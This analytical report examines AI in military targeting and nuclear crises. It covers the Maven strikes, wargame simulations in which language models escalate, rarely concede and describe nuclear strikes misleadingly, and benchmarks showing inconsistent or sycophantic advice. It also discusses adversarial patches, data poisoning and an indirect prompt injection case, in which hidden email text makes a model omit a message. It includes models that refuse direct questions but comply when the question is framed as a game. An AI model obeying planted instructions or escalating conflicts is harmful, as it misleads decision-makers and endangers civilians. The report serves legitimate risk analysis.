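The United States used its Maven targeting system in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That day an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials count at least 168 dead, including over 100 children under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

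The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, it was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. One possible explanation is that a person or program relied on a target record older than the wall. The images are consistent with this but do not prove it.

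No public finding establishes what part AI played, if any, including whether Maven proposed the school or a language model summarised the evidence for attacking it. The coordinates may instead have come from an old list that people had compiled by hand. It is also not publicly known what the person who approved the strike saw, or for how long. These details matter because they would help identify what went wrong. If the record was out of date, a careful reviewer using the same database would probably have approved the strike too, with or without AI. If a recent image of the wall was available but nobody had time to open it, the problem was the pace of the work.

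Maven's role is clearer in an earlier strike, during the October 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men. A third, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

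If the survivor was right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat. On Shabibi's account, the commander made the decision to attack, but the software had drawn attention to a car that nobody would otherwise have seen. Better detection gives people more things to judge, and it can increase the number of wrong attacks unless their ability to judge improves too.

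In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike had made that concern hard to dismiss, though it is not yet evidence about AI in particular.

### From targeting to nuclear warning

Military headquarters make thousands of targeting decisions, so an army could measure how often its reviewers catch a machine's mistakes and how that rate changes as the pace rises. Nuclear warning provides no such data. If the sources are accurate, the cases from Gaza are good evidence that an organisation can keep a person in the loop while leaving that person almost nothing to do, which could happen in any command that rewards speed.

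The Gaza reviews are much weaker evidence about how a president would treat a warning of nuclear attack. An officer with a hundred targets to clear may stop thinking of each one as a decision, but nobody would treat a nuclear launch as routine or earn a promotion by approving one. Officers at several command posts assess a missile warning at once, and during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 they argued with one another over the telephone. The Gaza reviewers are more like the bomber crews who started their engines on a standing instruction than like the president.

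The source of the time pressure differs too, since a general can order targeting to slow down but can't slow down a missile. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI will help much with nuclear warning, because leaders would need any time it saves to check whether it was right. This objection is serious when the only way to check a system is to work out how it reached its answer, but less serious when people can look at another sensor. American officers did that in November 1979 and took under six minutes to determine that the warning was false, without needing to understand the faulty computer.

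Even in missile warning, where physics sets the flight time, leaders have to decide before the missile lands only because their country has chosen to keep launch on warning as an option.

A war between nuclear powers could combine the two kinds of pressure. Commanders might choose a fast pace for conventional strikes, with reviewers approving hundreds of targets a day. One of those strikes might hit a radar or command post that the other side also needs for its nuclear forces. The other side's warning officers would then have to work with a broken sensor and under a deadline that nobody had chosen, and they would have reason to think the attack was deliberate.

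## Do AI advisers push towards escalation?

In the cases so far, a machine or its users got a fact wrong, such as whether a missile was in the air. A language model, which is an AI system trained on text to answer questions and write assessments, can also recommend what to do. Its advice could favour force even when every fact in it is correct. Researchers have looked for this bias mainly by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries.

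### The first simulations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which a single model ran eight nations. Each day for two weeks, the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. With each of the five models tested, the nations escalated at the start and did not significantly de-escalate later. Nuclear strikes were rare among models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. In the scenario that began peacefully, nuclear strikes made up 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose them about 7% of the time, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

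Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to escalate from scholarly writing, which covers how conflicts grow more than how they subside. They did not test this idea or have people play the same game for comparison.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 48 teams of national security experts. Both groups were given the same crisis near Taiwan and asked for recommendations to the American president. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The differences did not all point towards war. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting a new AI weapon pick targets.

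Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though those priorities included avoiding escalation. This may be because avoiding escalation came last, after protecting American lives and limiting damage to the ships.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side could see what the other was choosing.

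Payne placed 30 actions on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Returning to pre-crisis positions scored 0, all-out conventional war 100, a nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a threat to destroy major cities 850. The models saw descriptions of the actions without the numbers. Once a side was acting at the nuclear level, each turn carried a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push its action up by one to three steps. Only that side knew it was an accident.

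The best-known result is that 95% of the games included tactical nuclear use, meaning that in 20 of the 21 at least one side reached 450 or higher at least once. The defence analyst Peter Singer, in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), describes this as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but the figure is a share of games, not of choices. An average game contained about 31 choices. If players used a nuclear weapon at random in 2% of their choices, almost half of such games would include a nuclear strike.

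The threshold is also loose. A threat to destroy cities scores 850, so a side that made one without firing anything would apparently count. So would a side that crossed the threshold by accident. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. Singer also says a newspaper headline was accurate in calling the models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts", but no people played this game.

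Payne's counting method cannot as easily explain why the models so rarely backed down. They never chose any of the eight concessions on the scale, even when they were losing. Their mildest action was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of their choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The game's rules may have encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won. Making a concession therefore usually brought a side closer to defeat. Human players who noticed this might have escalated too, but there were none to compare with, so it is impossible to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game.

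Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns. The table leaves out wins in games a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Typical peak without a deadline | Typical peak with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | About 850 | About 850 |
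| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 175 | 900 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | Varied widely | Varied widely |

A deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than any other model's. Without one, it seldom went beyond moving nuclear weapons forward, and the other models took advantage. With a deadline, it reached 450 or higher in every game, against opponents that were playing as though it would hold back. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier caution as a sign that its resolve was "cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

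The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, each leader read that the opponent might launch within hours and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that answered with nuclear threats was partly following its briefing. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects. But a real crisis would probably combine a deadline with frightening circumstances, so a model that gives cautious advice in calm tests could still give aggressive advice when a leader most needs caution.

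### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* is a newer test that comes closer to advising, because the models recommend one action to a government instead of playing to win a game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios for it, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 questions, and asked eight models each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

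Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was in both this test and Payne's, and in Payne's it reached 450 or higher in 64% of its games. The same model can therefore look restrained when it answers a single question and reckless when it plays many turns against an opponent that keeps escalating.

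The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could therefore repeat the question until a model recommended one. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its runs, asking five times gives a 67% chance of getting that answer at least once.

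Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries do rely more on nuclear threats. But if the same tendency shaped a model's predictions of what North Korea would do, it might make an American leader more afraid of an attack. The pattern may not be stable, since models in an earlier benchmark with different scenarios were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

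The nuclear benchmark has no correct answers, and no experts answered its questions for comparison, so it cannot show that recommending a nuclear threat 22% of the time is too often. But it does show that a government would get quite different kinds of advice depending on which model it chose.

Models also differ in what they propose to attack. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of an air war between six nations, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Nations attacked at least one civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in 16.7% of simulations with Gemini 2.5, about a third with GPT-4o and 66.7% with LLaMA 3.1. The region made much less difference than the model. But Gemini attacked sites with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and power stations, 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in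 the South China Sea.

Deliberately attacking a civilian target is unlawful, so even one recommendation to do so is serious. But half of the 30 available actions were attacks or other uses of force, and five were attacks on civilian targets. If the models had chosen at random and the nations had taken all 252 actions allowed in a simulation, about 42 would have been attacks on civilian targets. LLaMA, which had the worst record, averaged 3.5 such attacks per simulation.

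The estimated number of civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or mixed-use site also rose over time, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A commander who tested such a system only with single questions would not see this increase.

### What a different prompt can change

Users can reduce some of these tendencies without any technical skill. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral 7B. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%. Removing almost all randomness from its output cut the score by 48%, while adding a short summary of escalation research cut it by only 8%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

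Their results show that users can steer a model, but users could also steer it towards escalation, perhaps unintentionally. Jensen and colleagues added one sentence saying that the country's survival was at risk and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points, and those of GPT-5.2 and GLM rose by about 4. The other five models showed no significant change. Officials in a crisis might write such sentences just to describe the situation as they saw it.

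A lower escalation score doesn't necessarily mean better advice. Elbaum and Panter tested one model ten times at each setting and did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A model that always recommended concessions would get a very low escalation score but be a poor adviser to a country under attack.

Even the language of the prompt can affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with one that had no nuclear weapons. By design, only language could cause any difference in the tenth round. Jensen and colleagues found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

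Several of the nine models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all of them took part when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse a staff officer who described the same decision differently.

Newer models have not been consistently better or worse. GPT-4 was much less violent than GPT-3.5 in the 2024 game of eight nations, but it matched the human experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did in the simulated Taiwan crisis. The companies behind Payne's three models have since released newer ones, and a government would need to test those with the instructions and data it planned to use.

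### How accurate advice can mislead

Close to a deadline in one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose to launch several nuclear strikes on military targets and described this as "a controlled but decisive matching move". The description was defensible because the plan spared cities, but it was also misleading, since a leader who read it might not picture several nuclear explosions or consider how the other side would respond. An accident in the game then turned the move into all-out nuclear war.

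Leaders can also be misled when the list of options leaves out the one an AI adviser would choose. The arms control questions in the nuclear benchmark offered only two answers, to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

The order in which options arrive may also matter. Singer notes that leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in the early days, before officials had time to reject them. Software that drafts options in seconds will often supply those first ideas.

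Precise numbers can make an estimate look better founded than it is. If a model gives a 74% chance that the other side is preparing a nuclear threat, nobody can check whether such warnings come true 74% of the time, because there have been too few nuclear crises. A single answer can also hide disagreement between runs. If three runs recommended a nuclear threat and two recommended no escalation, a screen showing only one run would report that output correctly but omit the disagreement.

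Language models also tend to agree with what their users seem to believe. In the earlier example, agreement from an AI that was right 80% of the time raised a leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 60% to 86%. If the AI instead agrees with the leader 95% of the time when the leader is right and 80% of the time when the leader is wrong, its agreement should raise the estimate only to 64%. The leader can't tell from a single answer which kind of AI gave it.

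Asking a model to simulate a debate between advisers may not help. When Lamparth and colleagues did this, they found a "farcical harmony" in the discussions. Describing the imaginary advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the recommendations.

### When imagined crises shape a real one

Generative AI can produce imagined crises with maps, timelines and probabilities, and these could change what leaders consider likely even if the AI recommended nothing. A recent theory describes three ways this might make a nuclear crisis less stable. The theory rests on argument and fictional cases written with the help of language models, so it offers no evidence of how often any of the three would occur.

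First, extreme scenarios may come to seem normal. Human analysts often hesitate to predict unlikely disasters because they will usually be wrong, which damages their reputations. A program has no reputation to lose, and could generate a Chinese nuclear response to an American naval patrol hundreds of times. Planners who kept seeing that outcome might begin to treat it as likely. The benchmark results give this concern some support in the case of nuclear threats, which models recommended fairly readily, but much less in the case of nuclear use.

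Second, software may classify ambiguous acts as hostile. After the United States struck Iran in 2025, Iran attacked an American base in Qatar in a way meant to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognised the restraint. A program that sorted events into categories might have recorded it only as an attack.

Payne's games provide some evidence that models can misread their opponents in either direction. On average, Gemini overestimated how far its opponents would escalate by 55 points on the scale, GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43, and Claude was almost unbiased. An adviser that overestimates escalation could increase a leader's fear of attack, while one that underestimates it could encourage a leader to push an opponent too far.

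Third, forecasts may change the behaviour they are meant to predict. In one fictional case, an American system puts the chance of Chinese missile strikes at 82%. The United States raises its alert level and disperses aircraft. A Chinese system then puts the chance of an American strike at 91%, and China mobilises its missile brigades. The American system treats the mobilisation as confirmation and raises its estimate to 95%.

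The last step is an error in reasoning. If China would have responded to the American alert the same way whether or not it was planning an attack, its response is not evidence of a plan, and the American estimate should have stayed at 82%. An officer who knew about the alert could point this out. The software could make the same correction only if someone had given it information about the alert and how a frightened opponent would react.

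Such spirals are not inevitable, even with models on both sides. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over alliances, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game ran for all 40 turns.

### From playing a leader to advising one

Singer objects that real leaders would never give a machine the role these simulations give it. He argues that politicians have too much confidence in themselves to let AI choose a Supreme Court judge, let alone decide on a nuclear launch, and that authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. He cites a study of more than 9,000 requests from the Chinese armed forces for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He also thinks leaders would not "blindly follow" an AI's advice against their own judgement.

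This is a good argument against treating Payne's games as forecasts. It is less persuasive about advice, because an adviser can shape a leader's judgement without overruling it. The experiments on automation bias found that people sometimes follow a machine against other evidence, but a biased adviser can do harm even if a leader never does this.

Leaders may not know that the advice they get came from a machine. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer at the American military headquarters for Europe who gives a language model data on Russian troop movements and asks it how to deter an attack. Drinkall describes a Pentagon project, Thunderforge, that is meant to draft operational plans for that headquarters and its Indo-Pacific counterpart. An option drafted by AI could reach the president as a general's recommendation. Singer himself accepts that AI can cause misperception and miscalculation,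 and thinks it is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war.

A general reviewing an AI's advice would probably reject an unexplained proposal for a nuclear strike, so the most alarming results of the simulations may matter least in practice. The general might not notice smaller biases, such as a summary that makes the other side seem slightly more hostile than it is, or a list of five options that includes no concession. The models' reluctance to concede in Payne's games could therefore matter more than their nuclear strikes, if it also appears when they give advice.

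Nobody has yet tested whether a real model's advice leads people to escalate. The simulations show what models choose when no person is involved. Burga's experiment involved people, but he wrote its false warning himself, so it doesn't measure how often a real model would produce one. Researchers could give some officials in a simulated crisis a language model's actual advice, give others advice from human staff, and compare how far each group escalates. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether the tendencies they measured change people's decisions in realistic settings.

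## How do these systems fail in a crisis or under attack?

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually decided when the machine would be wrong. In a real crisis, events are more likely than usual to differ from anything the developers prepared the system for, and an opponent is more likely to be trying to deceive it. Either can cause errors, yet the system's output may stay clear and confident, leaving the person checking it with no obvious sign that anything has changed.

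### Learning from attacks that never happened

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs differ from those its developers built and tested it on. It is a particular problem for nuclear warning systems because developers have only simulated attacks to work with. Other military AI has a milder form of the problem. According to *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), developers often have only small and sensitive datasets, because many events are rare and much of the equipment is restricted. Adding simulated images to real ones brings clear gains, so simulation is a sensible response to scarcity, but it becomes a problem when developers have little or no real data to combine it with.

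*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on object detectors, programs that find and label things in images. Detectors trained on simulated images often do much worse on real ones. One possible reason is that a model learns whatever features separate its training examples, including ones its designers didn't intend. For example, simulated images tend to vary less in fine texture than photographs, and a model could come to rely on a quirk like this.

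*Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) describes a network that learned to find objects on the road from simulated laser scans. Including simulated values for the strength of the returning light had helped more than anything else in earlier tests, but it made the network perform worse on real scans. The network had apparently learned a pattern that existed only in the simulation. A developer with no real scans to test on might have counted the values as an improvement.

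Training on real examples fixes much of this problem. In the same study, 400 frames of real data almost closed the gap. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) reports that another kind of detector improved almost in step with the share of real data in its training. Without real data, developers can still vary their simulations, which Hofmeijer and colleagues say often helps more than making them look realistic. But some real variation is unpredictable, so the researchers doubt that the gap can ever close completely. Developers also can't simulate a kind of crisis that no one has thought of.

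How much this matters depends on the task. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which nobody has accurate models or direct observations. A missile's path is mostly physics, and countries can collect real examples by watching their rivals' missile tests. Whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war depends on what people intend. Software that tracks missiles may therefore be fairly robust even when software that interprets launches is not. Tracking software can still face surprises, though. Singer notes that newer boost-glide weapons manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them.

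### How an unfamiliar event becomes a confident warning

The Arms Control Association describes a hypothetical algorithm that trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks and learned warning signs that mean little in practice. It might mistake a conventional strike for the prelude to a nuclear one. It could also give that wrong conclusion a high confidence score.

Suppose the software can classify events only as a nuclear attack or a quiet day. During a crisis, a rival fires four conventional missiles at a forward radar from a base that also houses nuclear missiles, and the radar goes silent. This combination appeared in 1 of every 1,000 simulated attacks, most of which involved hundreds of missiles, and in 1 of every 100,000 simulated quiet days. If the software starts by treating the two situations as equally likely, it will report a 99% chance of nuclear attack, because the combination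 is a hundred times as common in attacks as on quiet days. The score depends only on that ratio, so it doesn't show that the combination was rare in both.

If the software also considers a third situation, a limited conventional strike that would produce this combination half the time, and all three situations start out equally likely, the chance of a nuclear attack falls to 0.2%. The software's original estimate was high because its developers had left out the correct situation.

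The duty officer sees an alert and the figure of 99%. Checking a second sensor would not expose the error, because four missiles really are in the air and the radar really is silent. To catch it, the officer would have to know that four missiles aimed at a radar make sense in a conventional war but would be a strange way to open a nuclear one. Petrov reasoned similarly about five missiles. But this officer also knows that the software has been right on thousands of quiet days, which is little evidence of how it handles an event its developers never simulated.

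Asking the machine for an explanation may not help. CSET warns that language models can present incorrect information confidently and make up justifications for it. More data from past wars would not necessarily solve the problem either. Singer points out that records of fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan are poor guides to a different kind of war.

### Six ways to deceive a machine

An opponent can also cause errors on purpose. Singer reports that the Chinese military has used recent wargames to prepare for battles in which AI systems "work to distort each others' reality". The main methods of causing these errors require different kinds of access and leave evidence in different places.

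| Method | What the attacker needs | What the human sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing a sensor | A way to send that sensor a convincing false signal | Something that is not there, or is somewhere else | A different kind of sensor watching the same place |
| Altering the scene | Access to the object, and usually knowledge of the model | A map with an object missing or mislabelled | A person looking at the original image |
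| Data poisoning | A way into the training data, perhaps years earlier | Normal output until a particular cue appears | A source that does not use the model |
| Hidden instructions | A document that a language model will read | A plausible summary with something left out or changed | A person reading the original documents |
| Network intrusion | Access to a processing centre or its data links | The same false picture on several screens | Data that arrives by another route |
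| Fabricated images | Ordinary software and an audience | A convincing picture, often outside official channels | The government's own sensors, or a call to the place shown |

Spoofing means feeding sensors false signals so that they detect something that is not there. It is most likely to work against a sensor that operates alone. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that modern warning networks contain so many different sensors that corrupting the data from one or a handful would seldom change the overall picture. Attackers would need a separate way into each kind of sensor, and software that compares sensors can discard a reading that doesn't match the others. But she acknowledges that sometimes only one source can observe a launch site, and that sensors from a single supplier may all have the same weakness.

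Attackers can also alter the scene in front of a sensor. Researchers usually test this with printed patterns, which they adjust until a model no longer recognises a vehicle. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, first added patterns to aerial images digitally. Patterns placed around a car reduced the detector's score for it by up to 85.5% on average. When they printed the patterns and tested them outdoors, a pattern on the car's roof worked better than patterns around it, cutting the score to between about a fifth and a third of its normal value. The test favoured the attacker, who knew everything about the detector, a public model from 2018.

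Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found much weaker effects. In simulation, their patterns outperformed a control of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points against any of four detectors. Most of the apparent success came from having any object stuck to the vehicle. Outdoors they detected no effect, but their test could not rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%. The rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the printed patterns may have failed outdoors or worked as well as they did in simulation.

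These patterns mostly hide things, which is not always bad for crisis stability. A missile launcher that a rival cannot find is more likely to survive a first strike. But the same patterns could conceal preparations for an attack. The person at the screen would see no vehicle on the map and have no particular reason to open the photograph, where the vehicle and its odd roof might be easy to spot.

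### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

Attackers can also target language models through text, because the models learn from text written by strangers and process more of it in use. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data. The poisoned model often misbehaves only when its input contains a cue that the attacker chose. Ordinary tests may miss this because the testers don't know the cue.

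*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned training documents had a similar effect on models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. The paper found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a particular job, and calls for more research on defences.

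The result matters more for some military systems than for others. The civilian language models that armed forces are adopting were trained mostly on the open internet, according to Singer, and almost anyone can publish 250 documents there. A warning model trained on classified simulations would be much harder to poison, because an attacker would probably have to go through an insider or a supplier. Even a poisoned commercial model would behave normally until its cue appeared inside a military network.

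An attacker can hide instructions in an email or report, and a model asked to summarise it may treat them as orders. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition held to measure this. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models from 2025, in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

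Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. All 13 models were vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text hidden in a marketing email told the model to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack worked, the user saw a tidy, accurate list with that message missing. An attacker could use the same method to make an intelligence summary leave out a rival's notice of a military exercise.

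Attempts succeeded at about the same rate throughout the competition. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Participants could see the earlier conversation and the model's responses. A real attacker planting text for a foreign intelligence service to collect would see neither, and so would probably do worse. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

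Some models resist attacks much better than others, with a seventeenfold difference between the best and worst, but greater ability was only weakly related to greater resistance. The paper also cites work in which attackers who adapted their methods easily got past defences previously reported to have stopped every attack. A defence that passes a test may therefore still fail against an opponent who has studied it.

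### False data inside the network and false pictures outside it

When many sensors are combined, an attacker gains less from attacking any one of them and more from attacking the centre that combines their data. According to Schneider, cutting the centre's power or cooling would probably have only a brief effect, because there should be backups, and getting into its communication links is very difficult. In either case, people might at least notice the lost information. She worries most about an intruder who changes the data but leaves everything running, because the system would appear to work while showing officers a false picture.

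In November 1979, a test attack accidentally appeared on NORAD's live display, which gives an idea of how an intruder's false data would look. Officers could compare the display with direct sensor data, but that would be impossible if an intruder controlled a centre through which all the data passed.

An attacker can spread fabricated images without access to a military system. According to Singer, American and Pakistani leaders have both reacted to AI-generated imagery and spread it online. Ordering a strike is a much bigger step than sharing a false picture, and a government's own satellites could often expose a fake. But a leader may see the picture on a phone before any analyst does, and it may then affect how the leader interprets the official assessment.

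### What anyone knows about systems in use

Most of these measurements come from commercial models or laboratory tests. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), an announcement from the Pentagon's research agency, says that in most demonstrations of attacks, researchers had complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. Real attackers would usually have neither. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes the announced programme, says that nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

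SABER is meant to reduce that ignorance by having teams attack AI-controlled ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told applicants to consider effects on several sensors, such as a vehicle's cameras and laser scanner. This is a harder and fairer test than fooling one camera. But proposals were due in May 2025 and the programme runs for 24 months, so it should not finish before 2027. It also covers autonomous vehicles, not nuclear warning systems.

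DARPA was making the case for its own programme, so it had a reason to stress how little anyone knew. Its statement also supports neither side in the wider argument. The risk to fielded systems could be small, as the weak results with printed patterns might suggest, or skilled opponents might do better than the university researchers did.

### When a leader suspects tampering

An attack can do harm even if it changes nothing on the screen, because a leader who learns that someone has been inside the system may stop trusting it. Schneider thinks attacks on trust in data are the most dangerous kind. As algorithms become more complex, operators understand them less, so even a small manipulation could make operators distrust everything the system reports.

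Suspecting that a warning system has been hacked could make a leader much less confident in its alarms. In the earlier hypothetical example, an alarm during a crisis meant a 91% chance that an attack was real. If the leader thinks there is a 5% chance that an intruder controls the display and will make it show an attack whether or not one is happening, the same alarm means only a 16% chance.

Suspecting an intruder also makes the absence of an alarm less reassuring. If the leader trusted the detector, no alarm in that crisis would mean a chance of attack of about 1 in 10,000. If the leader thinks there is a 5% chance that an intruder is suppressing alarms, the figure rises to about 1 in 1,700. That is still low, but about six times higher, and a frightened leader may not estimate the chance of an intruder so calmly.

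If a country has a second-strike capability, doubt about an alarm may prevent a war, because the leader can wait and still retaliate if the attack is real. A leader without that capability has to rely on other evidence, such as a general belief about how hostile the other side is, and that belief is likely to be most pessimistic in a crisis.

A government in a crisis has little to gain from faking a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival, since the rival may fire back. A third party that wanted the two to fight would have more reason to fake one. The rivals themselves are more likely to try to blind each other's sensors or hide their own forces. But blinding a sensor can also look like the start of an attack, a possibility the old American crisis procedures took into account.

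Jon Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), published by the Nautilus Institute, warns of confused decisions and organisational breakdown when one side attacks the other's nuclear command and control. It adds that such attacks give governments rational incentives to misrepresent the balance of power. A government with a secret way into its rival's network has a reason to hide it, because revealing it would help the rival close it. The rival may then keep making threats it can no longer carry out.

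Some evidence is encouraging. Schneider herself notes that people have been very cautious about acting on signs of nuclear attack, both in past false alarms and in wargames. The wargame she has in mind is also the largest test of how people behave when they believe someone can hack their nuclear forces.

### A wargame about hacked nuclear forces

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the game with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour seized a disputed region. In the second, it invaded the team's own country and was considering a nuclear first strike. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, and nobody played the neighbour.

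The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. They told some teams that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. Other teams had both the weapon and the vulnerability, or neither. The researchers described the two in almost identical words, telling teams in both cases that the effect would last for an unknown time.

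| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams that had only the vulnerability struck first, although many scholars had expected vulnerable teams to do so before they lost the ability to strike. When asked, 60% of the players on these teams in the first crisis and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

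Every team that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon. If the four groups were equal in size, the percentages amount to about nine such teams, and the chance that all nine would have had the cyber weapon by luck is about 1 in 700. The weapon also encouraged conventional attacks. In the second crisis, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on its nuclear command. About half of the 39 added other kinds of attack, such as air strikes.

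Players seem to have trusted the weapon more than its description justified. In the second crisis, 82% of teams with only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92% of those that were also vulnerable. Just over 30% of teams without the weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players thought a cyberattack would be less escalatory than other options because it was covert. The neighbour's leaders might have disagreed when they found that they could no longer launch.

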